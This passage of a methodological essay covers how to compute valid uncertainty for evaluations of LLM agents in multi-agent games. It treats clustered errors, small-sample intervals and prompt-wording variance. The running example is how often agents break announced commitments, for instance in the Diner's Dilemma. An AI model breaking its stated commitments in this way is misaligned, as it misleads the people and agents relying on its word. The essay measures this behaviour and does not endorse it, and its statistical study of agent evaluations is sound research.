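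Llama's agents in El Farol earned 10 once and 0 in every other agent-round, for a mean payoff of 0.01. The standard deviation across the 1,000 agent-rounds is 0.32, which matches the paper's figure. Across the 20 game averages, it would be 0.04. The same is true of the trust scores. For example, the paper's standard deviation of 0.08 for Claude's scores in Weakest Link fits the spread of individual scores but is too large for the spread of game averages.

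For Claude in the Diner's Dilemma, the round-by-round rates limit how high ρ can be. It cannot be 1, because that would require some games with no breaks, and every agent broke its first announcement. The most dependent pattern that fits the published rates has all the later breaks in the same few games, which gives a ρ of about 0.45 and a margin of about 13 points. If decisions were independent apart from the change between rounds, the margin would be about 2.2 points. This is slightly less than the 2.7 in the table because the fall in the break rate after the first round happens in every set of 20 games and so adds no sampling error.

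The true margin could therefore be almost anything from 2 to 13 points. The 20-point standard deviation between games assumed earlier corresponds to a ρ of about 0.19, which puts the margin well inside that range. Publishing the break rate for each game, or 20 numbers per condition, would let readers calculate the margin instead of guessing it.

### Clustered standard errors

An analyst with the game-level data does not need to know ρ to get a valid standard error. In November 2024, Miller showed how to apply clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to model evaluations. Let *y* be 1 for a broken announcement and 0 for a kept one, and let *n* be the total number of decisions. Then

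clustered standard error = √[sum over games of (sum within the game of (*y* − overall mean))²] ÷ *n*.

The inner sum adds up the deviations of a game's decisions from the overall mean. If the decisions are independent, positive and negative deviations largely cancel. If a game has unusually many breaks throughout, the deviations accumulate, and squaring their total makes that game count heavily. Miller describes the result as a "sliding scale" between treating every decision as independent and treating each group as a single observation.

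The correction was large for some of the ordinary tests that Miller examined. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, it was 1.62 with clustering and 0.86 without. The MGSM figures imply a design effect of about 3.5 and, with ten versions per question, a ρ of about 0.28. A ρ of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for an illustration, although translated questions are poor evidence about agents that react to each other.

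When all games have the same number of decisions, the formula becomes much simpler. The inner sum is then *m* times the distance between the game's mean and the overall mean, and *n* is *Gm*, so the *m* cancels:

clustered standard error = √[sum of (game mean − overall mean)²] ÷ *G*.

The method from the first section, which takes one mean per game and divides their standard deviation by √*G*, gives

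√[sum of (game mean − overall mean)² ÷ (*G*(*G* − 1))].

The two standard errors differ by a factor of √((*G* − 1) ÷ *G*). The clustered one is 2.5% smaller with 20 games and about 5% smaller with 10, so a spreadsheet with one row per game is enough for most commitment studies. With only 10 or 20 games, both standard errors also need a multiplier larger than 1.96.

The choice between pooling decisions and averaging game means matters more when games differ in length, for example because a game ends once trust collapses. The pooled break rate weights every decision equally, so longer games count for more, while the average of game means weights every game equally. If games with many breaks end early, the pooled rate will be lower than the average. The analyst has to decide whether the claim is about a randomly chosen decision or a randomly chosen game.

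### Bootstraps, permutation tests and mixed models

Three other methods also respect the grouping, and each is useful for a different job.

A bootstrap over games estimates uncertainty by resampling whole games. It draws 20 games at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all 50 decisions from each. It then calculates the break rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual decisions instead would wrongly treat decisions from the same game as independent. For a simple average, the bootstrap gives nearly the same standard error as the clustered formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. The premeditation rate is a complicated estimate because it is a ratio whose denominator, the number of breaks, varies from game to game.

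A permutation test checks whether two conditions differ. If they do not, the games' condition labels should be interchangeable. The program shuffles the labels among whole games many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With ten games in each of two conditions, there are 184,756 possible arrangements, which is plenty for the test. Huynh and colleagues treat the game as the unit because its players share a history and a lottery. They use bootstraps for their intervals and permutation tests for their comparisons.

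A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly. For broken commitments it might be

log-odds of a break = overall level + effect of condition + effect of round + shift for this game + shift for this agent,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a break divided by the chance of no break. The model treats the shifts as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. It can use details that averaging throws away, such as an agent's place in the speaking order. Fréchette makes a similar point about auctions, where session averages cannot show how a bid depends on the characteristics of the bidder.

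This approach requires more assumptions. A model with only a shift for each game treats rounds 1 and 2 as no more alike than rounds 1 and 10, which is doubtful when agents respond to the latest round. The model is also hard to fit reliably when agents in some conditions never break a commitment.

The overall level is easy to misread because it describes a game with a shift of zero, not the average over games. Suppose such a game has a break rate of 10% and the shifts have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The average break rate over all games is about 20%, because games with large positive shifts raise the average more than games with negative shifts lower it. A paper that reports the 10% as "the break rate" would understate the average by half.

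For a simple comparison of break rates, few methods improve on computing one mean per game and running a permutation test on those means. A mixed model is worth the added complexity when the question is about rounds, roles or individual agents.

### Choosing the right group

Grouping decisions by agent misses most of the dependence within a game. If five agents each make ten decisions, the 50 decisions form 1,225 pairs, of which 225 involve the same agent in two rounds, 100 involve two agents in the same round, and 900 involve different agents in different rounds. Assuming correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, the average is about 0.27 and the true design effect is about 14. Grouping by agent captures only the 225 same-agent pairs and gives a design effect of 5.5, which makes the standard error about 40% too small.

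Sometimes even a whole game is too small to count as one independent observation. Economists often let participants change partners during a session, but only within a fixed subset called a matching group. If Ann plays Bob and Bob then plays Carol, Ann's behaviour can affect Carol even though the two never meet, so researchers commonly treat the whole matching group as one observation. The same applies to AI agents that keep their memories from one game to the next. In Shi and colleagues' design, agents start every game with no memory, which removes this link between games.

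Shared opponents are another reason to widen the group. Suppose an evaluator writes four partner characters, each with its own personality and bargaining style, and plays five games against each. If the claim is about partners in general, the study has sampled only four. Take the earlier 20-point standard deviation between games, and assume that half of the variance comes from the choice of partner. The standard error is then

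√(200 ÷ 4 + 200 ÷ 20) = 7.7 points,

compared with 4.5 points if all 20 games had separate partners. More games against the same four characters would shrink only the second term.

Whether a shared opponent is a problem depends on the claim. In one of Huynh and colleagues' designs, a model plays with five scripted partners that always contribute nothing. The games can still count as separate observations, even though they share that script, because the script is part of the condition and the results are meant to apply to partners of exactly that type. Anything that someone repeating the study to check the claim would choose afresh, such as new partner characters, is a source of sampling error, and games that share it belong in the same group.

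Static effects can link separate games too. Fréchette's deliberately silly example is an auction experiment with eight sessions, in which bids go up whenever a tall research assistant runs the session. If he runs every second session, the averages of those sessions share an error that averaging within each session cannot remove. If he runs all four sessions of one treatment, his effect is indistinguishable from the treatment's, and no choice of standard error can fix the comparison. An AI lab would have the same problem if it ran all of one condition on Monday and all of another on Friday, and the provider changed something in between. Mixing the conditions in random order takes almost no effort and prevents this.

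### How much averaging costs

One objection to analysing whole games is that it wastes data. Fréchette gives an example with two treatments, four sessions per treatment, 16 people per session and ten repetitions each, which makes 1,280 observations but only eight sessions. The smallest difference that would count as significant is more than 15 times larger with session averages than with individual observations.

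This comparison makes averaging look much worse than it is, because Fréchette assumes for simplicity that session averages vary as much as individual observations do. That can happen only if everyone in a session behaves identically (ρ = 1). In that case the data contain only eight pieces of information, and the larger analysis only appears to be more sensitive. If ρ were 0, the averages would vary far less than individual observations. The threshold would then rise by only about 25%, and that rise would come from the larger multiplier that a test with eight data points needs.

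Averaging is not always the cautious choice. Fréchette constructs a small data set with three sessions per treatment and two values per session. The session averages are 4, 5 and 6 under one treatment and 7, 8 and 9 under the other. A rank test on these averages finds a difference at the 10% level, but a conventional test on all 12 values does not. The two values in each session are six apart, so the averages vary much less than the individual values. Games in which agents divide the roles between them, as GPT seems to do in the Volunteer's Dilemma, could produce the same pattern. The game is still the right unit of analysis there, but using it makes the standard error smaller instead of larger.

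### Decision counts in published studies

Many papers on games between AI agents emphasize the number of decisions. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) report 47,520 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These come from 4,320 games, ten for each of 432 combinations of model, language, payoffs and other settings. Half of the games last ten rounds, and these account for 43,200 of the decisions. The paper's main charts use a better unit, showing total penalties for whole games with confidence intervals. The researchers also suggest that the unstable results in their other game, the Battle of the Sexes, may be partly due to fewer runs.

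*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next study, tests whether agents can coordinate by sending each other sequences of numbers. It reports 4,800 rounds for each set of rules in the repeated games, but each plotted average uses only the final rounds of 20 two-agent games. This avoids the dependence between rounds but leaves 40 decisions per average. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between partners' decisions, a cooperation rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The paper compares eight communication settings without giving such margins, so its smaller differences could easily be noise.

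It also correlates the round-by-round cooperation rates in each setting with those of agents that talk in ordinary English. The correlation is 0.486 when agents send decimal numbers as a code and 0.435 when they send nothing. The researchers take the first figure as a sign that the numbers partly support coordination. However, successive rounds come from the same games, so they are not independent, and a gap of 0.05 is too small to draw a conclusion from.

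Huynh and colleagues list their designs by number of games and use whole games as the unit in their intervals and tests. A paper can also report the number of decisions, as long as its analysis uses the number of games. That number usually appears as the runs, repetitions or trials per condition, and readers should treat it as the sample size unless the paper gives a reason not to.

### Intraclass correlation as a reliability score

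Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the same statistic as a measure of how consistently an agent performs, so for them a high value is good. Their groups are questions, and the observations in each group are repeated attempts at the same question. A high value means that the agent nearly always solves some questions and nearly always fails others, so one attempt at a question usually predicts the next. They call values of 0.75 or more good and values below 0.5 poor. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o's value was 0.304 and GPT-5's was 0.629.

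In a commitment study, the groups are games, and a high intraclass correlation means that later decisions in a game add little to the first few. Repeated attempts at the same question reduce precision in the same way. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, GPT-5 attempted 50 questions 64 times each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.496. The design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.496, or about 32, so the 3,200 attempts give about as much precision as 100 independent ones. One formula in the paper treats all attempts as independent and would give a margin of 1.5 points around GPT-5's accuracy of 77.3%. The interval in the paper's results extends about 8.5 points each way, close to what the design effect predicts.

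With few attempts per question, the score is too high. GPT-4o's value on the hardest GAIA level fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64. This is partly because the average of two attempts is noisy, and Mustahsan and colleagues count that noise as a difference between questions. Anyone estimating ρ from games should first subtract (variance within games ÷ *m*) from the variance of the game means. With 50 decisions per game the correction is small, but with two or three it can be most of the estimate.

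The score also depends on how much the groups differ, not just on consistency. GPT-5 was more accurate than the web-searching version of GPT-4o on FRAMES, but its intraclass correlation was lower, at 0.496 against 0.735. Its variance within questions was higher, at about 0.090 against 0.063. But its variance between questions was also about half as large, at 0.088 against 0.174, which would have lowered the score even if GPT-5 had been just as consistent. In the extreme case, Claude had no breaks in Weakest Link, so both variances are zero and the intraclass correlation is zero divided by zero.

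## What can be concluded from very few games

The clustered standard error treats the game as the unit, but it is accurate only when there are many games. The studies described so far ran 10 or 20 games per condition. With so few, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. The problem is worst when agents nearly always keep their word, nearly always break it, or keep it throughout some games and break it throughout others.

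### Where the usual interval goes wrong

The usual interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. With few games, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, and the interval is too short whenever that estimate is too low.

A t-based interval allows for this by using a larger multiplier, taken from Student's t distribution, that depends on the number of games minus one. If the game means are normally distributed, the interval covers the true mean exactly 95% of the time. The table shows how much difference the larger multiplier makes with the 20-point standard deviation between games assumed earlier.

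| Games | t multiplier | 95% margin using t | True coverage if the analyst uses 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | ±24.8 points | 87.8% |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±14.3 points | 91.8% |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±9.4 points | 93.5% |
| 30 | 2.05 | ±7.5 points | 94.0% |

With ten or more games this correction is small, and any statistics program will make it. It doesn't help when the data are far from normal. Suppose agents keep every promise in 90% of games and break every promise in the other 10%. The true break rate is 10%, but there is a 35% chance that no promises are broken in ten games. The standard deviation is then zero, so the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier. The "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time with ten such games, and about 88% of the time with 20.

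### Intervals for yes-or-no outcomes

When each game is effectively a single yes or no, it can be analysed like a question that a model gets right or wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of such questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

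With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With ten questions, its coverage can be at most 82% if the true accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. All eleven possible scores are then equally likely, and for two of them, 0 and 10, the interval has no width and so misses the true accuracy. Bootstrap intervals also did badly, since resampling ten identical results always gives the same result.

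Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and they also tested an "exact" method:

- The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains every true rate that a binomial test would not reject. Its coverage is at least 95% by construction, but it is usually wider than necessary.
- The Wilson interval contains every rate θ whose distance from the observed rate is at most 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) ÷ *G*), where *G* is the number of games. Because the standard error is calculated from θ and not from the observed rate, it does not vanish when the observed rate is zero.
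- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data. With a uniform prior and *x* games that contain a break, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *G* − *x*), and the interval is its middle 95%.

Here is what each gives for the share of games that contain a break, if none or two of 20 games do:

| Method | 0 of 20 games | 2 of 20 games |
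|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% to 0% | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Exact | 0% to 16.8% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 3.0% to 30.4% |

The differences between the last three rows hardly matter. The usual interval either has zero width, wrongly implying certainty, or includes negative rates. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

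Their simulation slightly favors the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When they drew them from other distributions, the method's coverage generally stayed at or above that of the usual interval. Averaging over all accuracies also makes the usual interval look more reliable than it is in the cases that matter here, because that interval fails most often when the true accuracy is near 0 or 1. Four of the 18 single-model conditions in *When Agents Lie* have break rates within four percentage points of 0% or 100%.

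The paper's argument against t-based intervals is less convincing. In its comparison of two models, t-based intervals had better coverage than the usual ones, but with few questions they were more than 1 wide. The paper's objection is that the interval from 0 to 1 always covers the truth. That is true of a single accuracy, but a difference between two accuracies can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The mean of 50 decisions in a game is also usually less extreme than a single right-or-wrong answer. A t-based interval is reasonable for a break rate whose game means cluster in the middle, and a Wilson interval is better for the share of games with a break.

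Comparing two conditions is harder, and reasonable methods can disagree. Suppose agents break a commitment in none of 20 games under one condition and in four of 20 under the other. With uniform priors, the probability that the second condition has the higher true rate is 97.6%, and the 95% Bayesian interval for the difference just excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, the traditional choice, gives a non-significant p-value of 0.11, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative for small samples. Either analysis is defensible, but a researcher who runs both and reports the more convenient one can no longer claim a 5% false positive rate.

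### Zero breaks in 1,000 decisions

The exact method can also put an upper limit on Claude's true break rate in Weakest Link, where Shi and colleagues recorded no breaks in 1,000 decisions. Suppose first that each decision has the same chance *p* of being a break and that all decisions are independent. The chance of no breaks is then (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.3%, so 0.3% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. (Only an upper bound is needed, since the rate can't be below zero.)

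If only the games are independent, the data are 20 clean games. Let *q* be the chance that a game contains at least one break. Then

(1 − *q*)^20 = 0.05, which gives *q* = 13.9%.

The 0.3% bound limits the chance that a particular decision is a break, and the 13.9% bound limits the chance that a game has any break among its 50 decisions. The bounds would agree exactly if decisions were independent, because a 0.3% chance per decision would then produce a break in 13.9% of games. If decisions within a game depend on each other, only the 13.9% bound remains valid.

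It would be wrong to read the 13.9% as a possible break rate of 14% without a further assumption, because

break rate = *q* × (average share of decisions broken in games that have any break).

If every affected game had one break in 50 announcements, a *q* of 13.9% would mean a break rate of about 0.28%. If agents broke half their announcements in those games, the break rate would be about 7%. It would reach 13.9% only if they broke every announcement in them.

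Twenty clean games contain no information about which of these patterns Claude would follow. Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian model for grouped data that makes the assumption explicit. Each group has its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and a parameter *d* controls how much the groups differ. In their simulations, only this method had correct coverage at every sample size; clustered standard errors did not when there were few data. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1 ÷ (1 + *d*). If it were 0.5, the upper bound on Claude's break rate would be about 3.3%, between the extremes of 0.3% and 13.9%. But with no breaks at all, the data provide very little information about *d*, so the bound depends heavily on the prior. Their default prior puts the median correlation at about 0.59, which is high for a game. Anyone using the model should report results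 for several priors.

The bound on *q* needs no such assumption, and it shrinks slowly. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean games. Getting it below 5% takes 59 clean games, and getting it below 1% takes 299. If one of 59 games has a break, the bound rises to 7.8%, and getting it back below 5% takes 93 games in total with no second failure. Adding rounds to each game does not lower the bound for games of that length, but it does change what is being estimated, because a longer game has more opportunities for a break.

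### When a few groups carry all the information

Real evaluation results show that resampling can fail badly with few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a large pool in which many problems are variants of the same template. Each set came from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates. As the number of templates fell from 100 to 10, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.65 to 9.24 points. The usual interval stayed about the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

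A bootstrap that resamples whole templates did better, but its coverage still fell to 93% with 20 templates and 85% with 10. Qiu spread the ten templates over three difficulty levels, which left only three or four per level to resample. Ten games in a single condition are a slightly easier case. If the game means were normally distributed, a bootstrap interval would contain the true value about 90% of the time.

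On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, bootstrap intervals had 53% coverage with 40 tasks from two repositories and 0% with one repository. This shortfall is partly bias, because Qiu chose repositories with equal probability although some contain far more tasks than others. But resampling one repository also can't capture how much results vary between repositories. Similarly, an evaluator can't estimate variation between games from a single long game.

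Qiu multiplies the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, using an intraclass correlation estimated from a separate pilot. This brought coverage on the concentrated designs back to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate. It did not work for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. A commitment study could apply the same correction to its break rate, using games from an earlier study of a similar condition. Applying it to the share of games with no break would be unwise, because that share also depends on many attempts at once.

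### The wild cluster bootstrap

Economists often have data from only a few groups, and a popular method for such data is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller introduced in 2008. To test whether two conditions have the same break rate, the program first fits the data as if they did and records how far each decision lies from that fit. It then flips a coin for each game and, on tails, reverses the signs of all that game's deviations together, which preserves the dependence between its decisions. The program adds the deviations back to the fitted values, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this for many sets of coin flips. If very few of the resulting statistics are larger than the real one, the difference is significant.

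In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, the wild bootstrap performed well with as few as five groups. Canay, Santos and Shaikh proved in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters* that one version of the test is valid with a small, fixed number of large groups. A common variant divides the estimate by its standard error, and its false positive rate can exceed the target by up to about 0.8 percentage points with eight groups.

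Their conditions rarely hold in a commitment study. The groups must be similar in how the explanatory variables vary within them, and Canay and colleagues note that this is hard to satisfy when treatment is constant within a group, as an experimental condition is within a game. Dependence among a game's rounds must also fade enough for the game's average to settle as the game gets longer. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, point out that even the simplest model of grouped data, in which each group has its own permanent shift, violates this requirement. A game in which one early betrayal harms cooperation in every later round would violate it too.

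With five games in total, the test that Canay and colleagues analyse can never reject at the 5% level, because there are only 2^5, or 32, patterns of coin flips. These come in mirror-image pairs that give the same result in a two-sided test, and one pair reproduces the real data, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%. Using six possible multipliers instead of two increases the number of patterns to 7,776, but their proof does not cover that version.

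MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for almost any regression with grouped data, at least as a check. They argue that no minimum number of groups is always safe, since 20 can be enough for ordinary clustered standard errors in very favourable cases, while 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. The worst cases have one group that is much larger than the rest, or a treatment that only a few groups receive. When only one group receives the treatment, the clustered standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five. The wild bootstrap tends to err in the opposite direction and may almost never detect an effect.

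Twenty games of equal length in each of two conditions are close to the favourable case. If the experimenter also assigned games to conditions at random, the permutation test described in the last section is simpler than the wild bootstrap and does not require its assumptions about long games. The wild bootstrap is more useful when the analysis includes other variables, such as speaking order, but it is suspect when either condition has six games or fewer.

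### A test that could not succeed

Even a valid test can be useless with too few games. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated the use of a language model to influence a network of 80 agents towards cooperation. They compared three regimes: unrestricted influence, a filter that blocks forbidden messages, and a fuller "constitutional" system that also limits how strongly messages affect the agents. They ran each regime with five seeds and scored it on five measures, including cooperation, autonomy and an overall ethical score.

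On four of the measures, every run of the full system scored higher than every unrestricted run, which is the clearest result possible. But ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, and two of these separate the scores perfectly, one in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 252, or 0.0079. The researchers compared three pairs of regimes on five measures, making 15 comparisons, and used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.12, so no result could have been significant at the 5% level.

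One more seed per regime would have made a significant result possible. With six runs in each group, perfect separation gives a p-value of 2 ÷ 924, or 0.0022, which the correction raises to 0.03. With three runs per group, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so the test can't reach significance even without a correction. Researchers can calculate these minimums before running any games.

de Curtò and de Zarzà acknowledge that five seeds are too few for the corrected test and rely instead on Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Their values run from 4.9 to 10.7 for these four measures, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But the standard deviation here measures only how much reruns of the same simulation differ, which is very little when each run averages over 80 agents. The actual difference in the ethical score was 0.737 against 0.650.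 The difference in autonomy is also partly built in, because the program calculates autonomy by subtracting a multiple of the agents' exposure to influence, and the full system directly reduces that exposure. The effect is almost certainly real within the simulation. The failed test is no evidence against it, and the huge values of *d* do not show that it would be large anywhere else.

The bootstrap intervals have a related weakness. With five values per group, such intervals are typically more than a third narrower than t-based ones. The gaps between the full system and the unrestricted one are large enough to remain clear with the wider intervals, but the difference in ethical score between the full system (0.737) and the simple filter (0.726) is not clear with either type.

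### Why significant effects from small studies tend to be too large

A small study can detect an effect only if its estimate happens to be large. Suppose the true difference in break rates between two conditions is 10 points and the standard deviation between games is again 20 points, which we treat as known to simplify the arithmetic. An estimate is then significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

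| Games per condition | Smallest significant difference | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.8 points | 12% | 31 points |
| 10 | 17.5 points | 20% | 23 points |
| 20 | 12.4 points | 35% | 17 points |
| 80 | 6.2 points | 89% | 11 points |

With 20 games or fewer per condition, every significant estimate in this example is larger in magnitude than the true difference, because an accurate estimate of 10 points would not be significant. With five games, significant estimates are on average about three times the true size, and about one in 40 has the wrong sign. A reader who sees "a 31-point difference, p < 0.05" cannot tell from that alone that the true difference is 10 points.

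This also explains why striking results often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Grok's apparent response to risk in the collective-risk game may be an example. It shrank by more than two-thirds in the rerun, although it was almost unchanged at temperature zero.

The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, not from the small sample. Across all possible studies with five games per condition, including those with no significant result, the average estimate in this example is exactly 10 points. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by reporting every estimate with its interval, significant or not. Shi and colleagues report break rates for all 18 single-model conditions, so their results are not selected this way, but a reader who quotes only the most extreme rates is again selecting results.

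## How prompt wording changes the result

The intervals in the last section all describe games played under one prompt. A different wording might have produced a different break rate. A study that uses one wording therefore has a sample of one from the possible wordings, no matter how many games it contains.

A study that runs all 20 of its games under one prompt can't show how much its result depends on that prompt's wording. The prompt's effect on the agents is common to every game, so the differences between games don't reflect it. For a claim that extends to other prompts, the 20 games count as a single group, and estimating the variation between groups requires at least two.

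### The variance of an average over wordings

Suppose each wording has its own true break rate, which is the average over endlessly many games played under it. These true rates scatter around an overall mean with standard deviation σ_w, and the games under any one wording scatter around that wording's rate with standard deviation σ_g. For *W* independently chosen wordings with *G* games each,

variance of the overall mean = σ_w² ÷ *W* + σ_g² ÷ (*WG*).

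This is Wang's formula with wordings as the items and games as the replays, so extra games shrink only the second term. With only one wording (*W* = 1), the variance is σ_w² + σ_g² ÷ *G*, so the standard error cannot fall below σ_w. The table assumes a σ_w of 10 points and, as earlier, a standard deviation of 20 points between games.

| Games, all under one wording | Standard error calculated from the games | True standard error | How often the "95%" interval contains the overall mean |
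|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 points | 11.0 points | 58% |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 10.1 points | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 points | 10.0 points | 7% |

Adding more games under one wording makes the interval less likely to contain the overall mean, because the interval narrows around the rate for that wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated evaluations, where the coverage of ordinary intervals fell as the number of test items grew. In this example, 20 games spread over 20 wordings would give a standard error of 5.0 points, less than half that of 20 games under one wording.

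A company that will deploy exactly the prompt it tested can ignore σ_w. But a claim such as "this model keeps its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma" isn't limited to one prompt, so its error has to include σ_w.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have faced the same problem. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised experiments that tested a small set of words on many people and then drew conclusions about words in general. Suppose an experimenter times people as they read ten nouns and ten verbs. If those verbs happen to be harder, people will read them more slowly, and testing more people will only make the difference look more certain. The usual analysis treats the words as fixed, so its result applies only to those 20 words. Clark argued that researchers should treat the words, like the people, as a random sample, and that several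 well-known findings became doubtful when they did.

Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in 2012. Experimenters in that field often show every participant the same few photographs or stories, so they recommended mixed models that treat both participants and stimuli as random. They later showed that if the number of stimuli stays fixed, power levels off below 100% however many participants are added. The formula above has the same limit, with games in place of participants.

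Treating the prompt wording as fixed amounts to assuming σ_w = 0 in every claim that goes beyond the tested prompt. One objection to treating it as random is that researchers choose words and prompts by judgement, so the population they come from is vague. The exact value of σ_w does depend on how the researcher produces the wordings, but that is a poor reason to assume it is zero.

### Which changes count as a rewording

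Averaging over prompt wordings makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Messing's model requires this, so the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring must stay the same across wordings. The table gives invented examples of four kinds of change to a commitment-keeping prompt.

| Change | Example | Should behaviour stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Say which dish you intend to order" becomes "State the dish you plan to order" | Yes, since the aim is to keep the meaning |
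| Format | A paragraph of rules becomes a table | Usually, unless the new layout adds labels or changes the emphasis |
| Framing | The "cheap" and "expensive" dishes become the "considerate" and "greedy" ones | Not necessarily, since the payoffs are the same but the labels suggest a judgement |
| Persona | "You are one of five diners" becomes "You are a ruthless negotiator" | No, since the agent has new instructions |

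σ_w should include only paraphrases unless the evaluator can justify including other prompt changes. Effects of framing and persona can be worth studying, but an evaluator should report them as separate conditions, because a break rate averaged over a ruthless negotiator and an ordinary diner describes neither.

In a commitment study, replacing "announce" with "promise" or "commit to" alters the prompt's meaning, because those verbs suggest an obligation. Shi and colleagues' prompts never instruct an agent to keep its word, so using "promise" would change what their break rate measures.

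### One persona in three formats

Changes to a prompt that look trivial can have very large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 games per condition. In each round, the players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The players made no announcements, so the outcome measured was the cooperation rate.

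Both players received the same persona, written as sentences, bullet points or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the sentences and 23.0% with the bullet points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 62 to 88 percentage points. A researcher who had tested only one of these two formats would have confidently concluded either that the model almost always cooperates or that it usually defects.

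The next table gives the change in cooperation in percentage points. Its last two rows give the largest difference between any two versions of the game's description and between any two ways of presenting the history of play.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: sentences to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: sentences to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
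| Persona: bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Game framing, largest difference | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Memory format, largest difference | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

For every model except DeepSeek, the persona format affected the result more than the framing or the memory format did. For Gemini, the differences between framings and between memory formats were not statistically significant.

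The sentence and bullet versions of the persona differ slightly in meaning, although the study treats all three personas as matched in content. The sentence version begins "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" and mentions competition only at the end of its second sentence, in the phrase "while staying competitive". The bullet version gives four instructions of equal rank, including "Stay strategic and competitive". Maximizing long-term payoff and staying competitive can conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, a good long-term payoff, but a player who wants to beat its opponent has to defect at some point. Giving competition its own line may therefore change what the agent tries to achieve.

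The bullets and the table are a much closer match, since they contain the same four instructions almost word for word. GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points more with the table. The remaining difference is that the table has labels, with the long-term payoff under "Goal" and competitiveness under "Style", which could suggest that the payoff takes priority. That would explain the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude, but Gemini cooperated equally often with both versions. Adding the same labels to the bullets would separate the effect of the labels from that of the layout.

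One of the framings also wrongly describes cooperation as "safer" and defection as "riskier". A defector in this game always earns at least 1 point, while a cooperator can earn nothing, so any effect of this framing could come from the false description rather than from the mention of risk.

The framing results contain another wording effect that the study does not discuss. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more when the prompt called the actions cooperating fairly and exploiting than when it used the standard labels, so its rate with the standard labels was at most 80.7%. In the persona experiment, which used the same persona sentences and the same standard labels, its rate was 98.2%. The most likely reason for this gap of at least 17.5 points is that the two experiments described the rules in different words, although a change at the provider could also have contributed.

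### Interaction can enlarge the effect or hide it

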